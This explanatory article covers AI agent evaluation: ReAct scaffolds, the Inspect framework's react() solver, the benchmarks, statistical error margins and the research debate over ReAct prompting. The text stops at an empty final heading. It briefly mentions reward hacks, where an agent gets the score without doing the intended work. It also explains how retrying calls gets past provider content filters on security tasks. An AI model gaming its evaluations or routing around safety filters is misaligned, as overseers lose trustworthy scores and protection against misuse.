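# ReAct scaffolds in AI capability evaluation and how solver design changes measured results

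## How an agent evaluation turns a model's behaviour into a score

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and a grader checks the result. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests to compare models and to learn early whether a model can do something dangerous. The model needs software called a scaffold (often called a "harness") to build its prompts, carry out the actions it requests and decide when to stop. The most common scaffold design is ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats.

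A score from such a test depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold's effect can be large. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites public leaderboard results in which GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, with one scaffold and 28.3% with another.

### From a model call to an agent

A language model receives text and produces text, which it handles as tokens, chunks of a few characters each. One round of input and output is a model call. The model retains nothing between calls, so its input must include anything it needs to know about earlier steps. Its output is only text, so a shell command it writes has no effect until another program runs it.

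A scaffold makes up for both limits. It sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. When the reply contains a tool call, a structured request to run one of those tools, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends the model the updated record. The full record of one attempt, including its reasoning, actions and results, is called the trajectory. The model and scaffold together make an agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together.

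### Tasks, solvers and scorers

A second layer of software, the evaluation framework, loads the tasks, runs the agent on each one, grades the answers and logs everything. A widely used open-source example is the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, replaced its in-house framework with Inspect in January 2026 (METR, 2026).

An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of problems with their target answers, a solver that produces an answer to each problem, and a scorer that grades the answers. The solver can be a single model call. For SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Inspect's example sends each question to the model once and has a model grade the reply against the target. The solver can also be a whole agent working over many turns. (Inspect uses the word "task" for the entire bundle. Anthropic and most benchmark papers mean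 a single problem by it, which Inspect calls a sample.)

An agentic benchmark also needs tools and a sandbox. The sandbox is an isolated environment, often a Docker container, that behaves like a small separate computer. The agent can install programs or delete files there without harming the host machine.

Scoring is harder for agents than for question-answering because what an agent reports can differ from what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the outcome to score is whether the reservation exists in the database. Depending on the benchmark, a scorer might match strings, run software tests, inspect a database or ask another model for a judgment, and any of these can go wrong. Anthropic describes a flaw found in an audit of one benchmark. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests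 check only one location, an agent that follows the instructions can still fail.

### One task from prompt to score

Inspect's tutorial includes a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard format in computer security. The agent has to find a secret string, the flag, hidden on a sandboxed Linux machine. The solver is Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, with one tool for shell commands and one for Python code. The agent can submit up to three answers, and the exchange is limited to 30 messages.

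The framework starts the container and copies in the challenge files. The scaffold then makes the first model call, with the instructions, the challenge description and the list of tools. Suppose the model outputs a plan to look around first and a request for a directory listing. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which shows an archive file. The model then issues a command to unpack the archive, which fails because the unpacking program is missing. It writes a few lines of Python to unpack the archive instead, searches the contents, finds a string in the right format and submits it. The scorer checks whether the target flag appears anywhere in the submitted answer. It does, so the task counts as solved.

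Small changes to the set-up could have reversed that result. Without the Python tool, the model might have been unable to work around the missing program. A limit of eight messages might have stopped the run before the search. If only one submission had been allowed, a wrong first guess would have been final. A scorer that accepted only the flag itself would have rejected an answer that gave the flag in a sentence. Even with identical settings, a second run might have gone differently, because models usually choose their words partly at random and one early choice changes what the model reads afterwards.

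### What the score depends on

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, list the model, the scaffold, the environment, the evaluator and the computing budget as joint causes of an agent's score. They imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold under the same conditions, the gap is evidence about the models, but only within that set-up. If each ran in an agent tuned by its own developers, the gap compares two complete systems and cannot be attributed to the models. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the published numbers look the same.

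Anyone who builds an agent for an evaluation has to make a series of choices:

- which tools to offer, in what format the model must call them, and what happens after a malformed call;
- whether the model acts step by step, plans first, or shares the work among several roles;
- the token budget, which caps how much text the agent may process and produce on one task;
- what to do when the trajectory outgrows the text a model can read at once, for instance compaction, which shortens or summarises the earlier parts;
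- how many submission attempts to allow;
- the generation settings, such as reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers) and the degree of randomness in its output;
- the service through which the evaluator reaches the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter can block a request before the model sees it, and a careless log will record that as the model's failure.

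Elicitation is the search for the choices that bring out a model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organisation's process. Its staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. Then they launch six runs on every task in a larger test set, under token and time limits. Afterwards they check whether the budget was enough and look for reward hacks, which are runs in which the agent got the score without doing the intended work. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

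### The benchmarks that recur

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants with 466 questions that are simple in concept but require web browsing, file reading or other tools. Each question has one short answer that a program can check by near-exact matching. In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many models through common scaffolds, uses the 165 questions of the public validation set. GAIA agents search the live web, so the same agent can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes.

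SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests check that the edit solves the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI released this human-checked version in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). All the frontier models OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses 484 of the tasks in its own evaluations.

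Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as building a Linux kernel from source. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a Docker container, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark comes with its own simple agent, Terminus 2.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 115 retail and 50 airline customer service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The benchmark scores each conversation mainly by whether the database ends in the correct state. It also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent tries at a task. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

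CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers, at three levels of difficulty, and an agent must answer every question about a paper correctly to pass (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, *CORE-Bench*, 2024). The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the hardest level using the coding agent Claude Code. The other four Opus 4.5 entries on the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page range from 31% to 42%. Checking the grades by hand then raised the 78% to 95.5%, so the scoring method also affected the result.

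METR's time horizon is a measure of difficulty that draws on many tasks at once. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it, and then fits a curve for each agent that relates success to that time. In its usual form the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. It does not mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours, and it covers mainly software, machine learning and security tasks.

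Equal ratios on this scale can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's task suite also had too few tasks at the top of the scale, and in May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours made with that suite were unreliable. METR's next update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

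### Success rates and their margins of error

The other benchmarks mostly report a success rate, the share of tasks the agent solved. Differences between success rates are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points, though it is also a relative improvement of 25%.

The tasks in a benchmark stand in for a much larger set that its makers might have written. Another selection would have given a somewhat different rate, and so would another run. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

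$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks. Take an agent that solves 9 of 15 tasks, or 60%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 15} \approx 0.126$, about 13 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, and intervals made like this should contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. Here it runs from 35% to 85%. The formula assumes a large number of tasks, so with 15 it is only a rough guide, but a method designed for small samples would not narrow the range by much.

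The same calculation shows what each benchmark can resolve when an agent scores 60% on a single run:

| Task set | Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | ±4.3 |
| GAIA, public validation set | 165 | 3.8 | ±7.5 |
| τ-bench, retail | 115 | 4.6 | ±9.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5.2 | ±10.2 |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 6.9 | ±13.6 |
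| CORE-Bench Hard, test set | 45 | 7.3 | ±14.3 |
| The 15-task example | 15 | 12.6 | ±24.8 |

Researchers often run only a subset of a benchmark's tasks, which makes the sample even smaller. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 with Terminus 2 solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench development tasks, or 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 74%.

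Some of the margins in the table are probably too small. The formula treats tasks as independent, but the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so an agent that does badly on one project may fail many of its tasks together. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions could triple the standard error on a reading-comprehension test.

Running each task several times averages out the chance variation between runs, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the set. In an example of Miller's, the probability of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Running every task twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For 15 such tasks, more runs would reduce the standard error from about 13 points to a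 limit of between 7 and 8. Counting six runs of 15 tasks as 90 independent results would therefore make the measurement look far more precise than it is.

How much repeated runs add depends on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every τ-bench retail task, it would have passed all eight tries about 2% of the time, but the measured figure was 25%. It must have passed many tasks almost every time and others almost never. METR saw a similar split with a GPT-5 agent on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

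Comparing two scaffolds is harder than measuring one because both results carry error. If each scores around 60% on a different set of 15 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 18 points, and a gap must reach roughly 35 points before chance is unlikely to explain it. It is better to run both on the same tasks and compare them task by task, since the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed falls to about 25 points. Miller recommends this paired comparison where practicable, and it requires no extra runs.

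## The ReAct method and the evidence for it

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", began as a prompting method. By 2022 researchers knew that language models answer many questions better when prompted to write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain of thought. But the model still had only its memory to draw on, so it could state a false fact and build on it. Other researchers had models choose actions in games, browsers and robot simulations, mostly without written reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two approaches by having the model write passages of reasoning, called thoughts, as it acted.

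### A thought as a kind of action

At step $t$ an agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment and takes an action $a_t$. It chooses the action on the basis of its context, which is everything that has happened so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, gives the probability of each action in a given context. In a language-model agent the model acts as the policy. The context is the text it reads, and the action is the text it writes. Normally the actions come from a limited set $A$, such as the commands of a game. ReAct enlarges that set:

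$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all language, and an action $\hat{a}_t$ in it is a thought. A thought is added to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, but it doesn't affect the environment or produce an observation.

Thoughts can help because working out the right next action from the context may take several steps. Without thoughts, the model has to go directly from $c_t$ to $a_t$. A thought puts an intermediate result into the text, where the model can read it at every later step. It might split a goal into parts, pick the relevant fact out of a long observation, or note that a search failed and suggest another.

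But $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, so an agent could hardly learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, which already had a strong command of language. They left its weights unchanged and gave it a few worked examples in the prompt, in which people had simply typed their thoughts alongside their actions.

### One question from start to finish

For question answering, the agent had three actions in a small Wikipedia interface. *Search* returned the first five sentences of the page with a given title, or five similar titles if no such page existed. *Lookup* returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, like the find function in a browser. *Finish* submitted the answer. The researchers chose this interface over better retrieval systems to force the model to find things by reasoning.

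One worked example in the ReAct paper concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The agent must find the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. In its first thought, it plans to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find the area's elevation. The search returns a general description. In its second thought, the agent notes that the description doesn't mention the eastern sector, so it looks up that term and finds that the sector extends into the High Plains. It searches for "High Plains" and finds that the name has two meanings. In its next thought, it chooses the American region, then searches for that page, which gives a rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. In a last thought, the agent identifies this range as the answer, and it finishes.

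The thoughts in this example are dense, with one before every action, which suits questions that mostly require reasoning. A household task may take dozens of moves, and a thought before each would mostly be wasted, so for such tasks the researchers wrote sparse thoughts and let the model decide when to produce one. In a game that required putting a clean knife on a countertop, PaLM produced five thoughts and sixteen actions. It began with two thoughts that laid out the plan and listed likely places for a knife. It then made eleven moves without producing another thought as it searched the cabinets, drawers and countertops. The other three thoughts came when it found the knife, picked it up and cleaned it, and each gave the next step.

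### Results on questions and claims

The 2022 scores are outdated, and Google has since retired PaLM. The scores are still useful because the researchers tested the parts of the method separately.

HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. In FEVER, the agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to do either. The ReAct prompt had six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. Yao and colleagues made the baselines by deleting parts of these examples. Removing the thoughts gave an act-only prompt ("Act"), and removing the actions and observations gave a chain-of-thought prompt. A stronger baseline sampled 21 chains of thought and took the most common answer.

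| Method (PaLM-540B, 2022) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then majority of 21 | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority of 21 first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. Those gains are too small to be strong evidence, because PaLM's ReAct score on HotpotQA also varied by two points between experiments. It was 29.4% in a separate comparison with GPT-3 on 500 randomly chosen questions, two points above its figure in the table. ReAct also did slightly worse on HotpotQA than a prompt with only questions and answers, so this narrow access to Wikipedia helped no more than PaLM's memory did. Looking things up helped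 more clearly on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ by a single detail.

The best prompting scores came from combining ReAct with sampled chains of thought. One combination ran ReAct first and used the majority answer from the chains of thought if the agent had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The other sampled the chains of thought first and switched to ReAct if their most common answer appeared in fewer than half of the samples. Systems trained specially for these tasks still scored much higher, at 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

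To compare how ReAct and chain of thought behaved, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA trajectories, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method. Hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, explained 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. It also appeared in 14% of the correct chain-of-thought answers and 6% of the correct ReAct answers.

Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought. One error characteristic of ReAct was a loop in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The researchers suspected that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, caused this. In another 23% of failures, a search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover. Most of the remaining failures were correct answers that did not match the reference exactly, such as "Israeli" where the reference had "Israel-American".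 Because chain of thought and ReAct tended to fail for different reasons, each could correctly answer some questions that the other got wrong.

### Results on tasks with many actions

The gains were much larger in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products.

On 134 ALFWorld games, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time and the best act-only prompt 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, reached 37%. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores inflates both methods' results, but the six ReAct prompts averaged 57%, and even the worst, at 48%, beat the best act-only prompt. On 500 WebShop requests, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for act-only prompting, about 29% for two agents trained on shopping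 data, and 59.6% for human experts. By the standard-error formula given earlier, the gap between ReAct and act-only prompting is more than four standard errors on ALFWorld and about three on WebShop, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. Yao and colleagues rewrote the ALFWorld examples so that each thought only restated the goal or the current subgoal, imitating an earlier robot-planning method called Inner Monologue. The best of these prompts reached 53%.

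The knife game shows how the weaker versions failed. The act-only agent picked up the knife, tried to clean it while standing at a countertop, and then repeated the same useless commands. The agent with restated goals wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, picked up a dirty one, and put it down unwashed. In a different game, a person edited two thoughts in a failing run, and the run then succeeded. This is only one case, but it suggests that the agent's actions followed from its thoughts.

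### The critique of the worked examples

Each ALFWorld prompt contained two solved games of the same type as the game the agent was about to play. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, suspected that this resemblance, more than the thoughts, explained the high scores. They left the games alone and altered only the examples:

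- **Position of the thoughts.** They gathered all the thoughts in an example into one plan at the beginning.
- **Content of the thoughts.** They replaced useful thoughts with a placebo, a generic encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step. In other versions they added failed actions, with or without an explanation, or reversed the order of the sentences.
- **Resemblance to the task.** They replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". They also swapped one or both examples for solved games of a different type.

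The peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an act-only baseline, the WebShop benchmark and more models. The table gives its ALFWorld success rates. The tests date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the others played 60.

| Model | Act (%) | ReAct (%) | Thoughts at the start (%) | Placebo thoughts (%) | Synonyms (%) | Both examples of another type (%) |
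|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4-0314 | not tested | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 13.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues found that putting all the thoughts at the start improved every OpenAI model's performance. Placebo thoughts did not reduce performance for three of the four models. When the two examples in the prompt came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly imitating a solved example that looked like the task, and that interleaved reasoning contributed little.

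The collapse in the last column has another possible cause. The basic prompt contained only a one-line instruction and the examples, so the model had to learn the game's commands from the examples. In the swapped condition, an agent that had to heat something saw only examples of putting things down. It might have failed because it had never seen the command for heating.

Two further tests on GPT-3.5 Instruct are evidence against that explanation. Success fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two. It fell from 18% to 0% when the examples showed heating, which includes placing an object, and the task was only to place one. The examples contained the necessary commands both times, so at least for that model, imitation must account for much of the success.

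The case against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Moving them to the start tests interleaving, but not whether reasoning helps, because the thoughts are still present. Placebo thoughts cut Claude 3 Opus's success rate from 56.6% to 30.0%, a drop of about three standard errors, so the content of the thoughts did matter for that model. The critics' strongest evidence is that GPT-4-0613 succeeded in 70.0% of games without thoughts and only 26.7% with them. The WebShop results add little because no model got above 8% under any prompt.

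Some of the low scores may also reflect a poor fit between model and scaffold. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld in every condition, including Act, because it wrote justifications before its commands and the scaffold could not parse them. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser, so that all models would face the same conditions. The zero is therefore almost no evidence about GPT-4o's ability to complete the tasks. An older GPT-3 model had reached 78.4% with the original ReAct prompts in 2022.

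### Agents that need no worked examples

Later models can follow a ReAct format from a description alone. For both GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, *DeReAct* (2026) uses a system prompt that instructs the model to give exactly one thought and one action in each reply and not to plan several steps ahead. The prompt doesn't include a solved task as an example.

The critics' main finding does not apply directly to such an agent, because its prompt contains no examples that the task could resemble. Resemblance could still matter if the model was trained on agent trajectories much like the benchmark's. The model would then, in effect, have seen solved examples beforehand, and changing the prompt would not reveal this.

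The doubt about whether interleaved thoughts help carries over better, as a reason to test them. GPT-4-0613 did much better without them, while Claude 3 Opus did somewhat better with them, so a result from one model doesn't reliably predict the result from another. Verma and colleagues did not rerun HotpotQA or FEVER. They confined their claims to sequential decisions in ALFWorld and said that other kinds of reasoning problems needed their own tests.

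### From prompted thoughts to trained reasoning

In the original paper, Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on two smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. Prompted ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA with these models, but it became the best of the four after they were trained further on 3,000 successful trajectories. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

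Developers now routinely train models this way. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, to teach it to reason before it acts and to request tools in a structured format. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how MiniMax built a reinforcement-learning system for long agent trajectories and collected training tasks in coding, search and office work. A scaffold for such a model still runs the ReAct loop, but it no longer has to prompt the model for a line beginning with "Thought".

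In 2025, Anthropic tested a "think" tool on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Calling the tool only adds text to the record, which makes it almost identical to a thought in the original 2022 ReAct method. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the share solved on a single try rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the model had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests. Anthropic didn't test that prompt without the tool, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tool. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%, and on SWE-bench it added an average of 1.6%. Anthropic later recommended the model's built-in extended thinking over the tool in most cases.

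Training models to reason between tool calls seems to help. *DeepTool* (2026) reports that models trained to use tools without this reasoning did clearly worse on mathematics problems. Keeping earlier reasoning in the context also worked better than discarding it, so a scaffold that removes reasoning between calls can lower a model's score. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), the strongest agents thought for longer and made fewer tool calls than weaker agents, and a larger share of their calls succeeded (more than 70%). This is a correlation, and better models may simply be better at both reasoning and using tools.

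### Do prompted thoughts still help?

Recent evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from small open models. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told six models from the Qwen3 and Llama families to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. On easy tasks, the instruction avoided some pointless calls with a smaller loss of accuracy. On hard tasks, it also suppressed calls that the models needed. It almost completely broke tool use in the Llama models, which described the call they were about to make but never made a valid one. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

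The same researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, recorded before the models had written anything. It scored 0.89 to 0.96 at predicting whether a task needed a tool, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore already contained this information, but the models used it badly in their written thoughts.

Other tests of forced reasoning found little or no benefit. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) required agents to call a think tool before every step on τ-bench and a phone-assistant benchmark, and performance did not consistently improve. Anthropic's agent could choose when to think, which may partly explain its better results. *ToolSearcher* (2026) added a reasoning step before each search for a suitable tool. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one measure of correct selection rose from 0.316 to 0.331 and another fell from 0.531 to 0.496.

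*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) trained search agents with one of two prompt templates, only one of which told the agent to think first. The agent built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.422 without that instruction and 0.403 with it. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 0.297 without it and 0.289 with it. These differences are small, but they are in the opposite direction from the 2022 results.

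There is at least one clear exception. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an agent for abstract visual puzzles with a scratchpad for thinking. Removing the scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved within two tries from 57.50% to 51.75%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Removing it also cut the cost by 32%. The experiment does not show whether the benefit came from the extra text or from having a separate place to write it.

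One plausible explanation for the mixed results is that thinking helps when it prepares an action and hurts when it replaces one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found both patterns in its trajectories. Thinking helped the agent divide a task, choose tools and track constraints, but sometimes the agent reasoned its way to a conclusion it should have checked.

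Built-in reasoning can go wrong in similar ways. Most models in *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, did better with thinking mode on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case with thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from a failed query by adjusting the query's parameters. With thinking on, it changed several parameters at once on every try and never found the right combination.

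The original comparison with an act-only baseline is no longer possible for some recent models, because it requires a model that does not reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared high reasoning with low. At the low setting, the model still produced about 200 tokens of reasoning per step. Claude Mythos Preview cannot run without thinking either, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, and by default it does not return the text of its thoughts. Yao and colleagues had counted readable thoughts among ReAct's advantages, because a person could inspect them to see why an agent acted. To inspect Mythos Preview's reasoning, an evaluator has to request summaries of it before the run begins.

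## How a ReAct solver runs inside an evaluation framework

Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, has a built-in ReAct agent called `react()`. Its core is a loop of about ten lines. The version in the institute's *Custom Agents* guide calls the model, runs any tools it requested, and stops when a reply contains no tool call. `react()` adds about a dozen options to this loop. Most of them guard against failures that have little to do with the task's difficulty, so each of these can change a score without any change to the model.

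### The loop

In simplified form, `react()` works like this:

```text
messages = [system prompt, task]
attempts_used = 0

repeat:
    if the run is at a limit: stop
    if compaction is on and the context is nearly full:
        shorten the model's input
    reply = call the model with messages and the list of tools
    add reply to messages

    if reply contains tool calls:
        run them and add the results to messages
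        if one of them was submit(answer):
            attempts_used = attempts_used + 1
            if attempts_used = attempts allowed: stop
            if the scorer marks answer correct: stop
            add an "incorrect" notice to messages
    otherwise:
        add the continuation message to messages

score the final output
```

In this loop, a thought is the text the model writes alongside a tool call, plus any built-in reasoning. The pseudocode leaves out retries after refusals and recovery when the context window fills up.

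### The prompt, the submit tool and the continuation message

The default system prompt tells the model to reason before it acts and to describe how its tool calls fit into its plan. It also explains how to submit an answer. Evaluators add their own instructions, such as the format of a flag. The models in the ALFWorld tests seem to have copied a worked example, but the default prompt doesn't contain one. The request for reasoning might help a model that otherwise acts too hastily, but it might hurt one like the Llama models in the previous section, which described tool calls without making them. If an evaluator removes the default text, the model has to rely on the submit tool's own short description to work out how to submit.

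Many ReAct loops end as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. But models sometimes announce a tool call and then don't make it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* page. The loop would then stop early, and the unfinished run would be scored. `react()` therefore gives the model a `submit` tool and normally continues until the model calls it. Evaluators can turn the `submit` tool off, in which case the agent stops at the first reply without a tool call.

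The way Inspect passes the submitted answer to the scorer can also affect the grade. By default, Inspect appends the answer to whatever else the model wrote in the same reply, according to the UK AI Security Institute's reference page *inspect_ai.agent*. Suppose a model discusses three candidate flags, including the right one, but submits a wrong one. A scorer that searches the whole output for the right flag could still mark the model correct. Extra text before a correct answer could also cause an exact-match scorer to reject it. The `answer_only` setting avoids both problems by passing on only the submitted answer.

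If a reply contains no tool call, `react()` adds a message that asks the model to proceed using its best judgement, or to call `submit` if it has finished. This rescues runs in which the model merely left out the call, but the reminder to submit may also affect scores. In April 2026, Inspect's version of 3CB, a set of hacking challenges, replaced an older agent with `react()`, which added this reminder. According to the changelog in the UK AI Security Institute's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the addition may bias models towards submitting earlier. That would lower the score of a model that needed more time and could raise the score of one that tends to find the answer but not submit it.

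Evaluators can write their own continuation message, or a function that decides what to do after each round. If the function returns text, `react()` adds it every time, even when the model has just called a tool. A function that returns text without checking whether the model called a tool would therefore interrupt an agent that was working well.

### Several submission attempts

`react()` allows one submission by default. If more are allowed, the task's own scorer checks each answer, and the agent is told when an answer is wrong and continues working. This matches how an engineer fixes a bug and reruns the tests, but if nobody would tell the agent that its answer was wrong in the real task, the extra attempts make the evaluation easier than that task.

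Extra attempts usually raise a score, but they could lower it if the scorer gives partial credit. By default, `react()` counts only a full score as correct, so an agent with a good but imperfect answer would have to try again and might end with a worse one. Evaluators can change this threshold.

The number of attempts is also easy to set by mistake. Inspect's version of 13 security challenges from Google DeepMind has a setting for the maximum number of messages, which is 50 by default. According to the changelog in the UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the code passed this number to `react()` as the number of submission attempts. An agent could therefore submit up to 50 answers by default, and the setting did not limit its messages. The benchmark switched to `react()` on 21 April 2026 and the maintainers fixed the error on 1 May, so it probably lasted about ten days.

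3CB had a similar fault, but with the maximum number of turns instead of the number of attempts. In one of its challenges, the flag consists of the names of three hidden users in alphabetical order. An agent that had found five plausible names could submit all ten combinations of three, whereas unlimited guesses would be almost no use for finding a long random flag.

### Refusals

A provider's content filter may block a request that is close to its threshold and let the same request through on another try. The `retry_refusals` option repeats the call a set number of times when the provider reports that a filter stopped it. Retrying can raise scores on security tasks, where such blocks are common. The option is off by default and responds only to the provider's report, so if the model itself declines in ordinary text, the loop continues without retrying the call.

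Retrying after a filter stop makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but it hides some of the blocked responses that matter when estimating how often the deployed system would assist an attacker. A scaffold that doesn't handle filtering sensibly can waste a whole run. For example, the older agent in 3CB would loop on repeated filter stops until it reached the message limit.

### Full contexts

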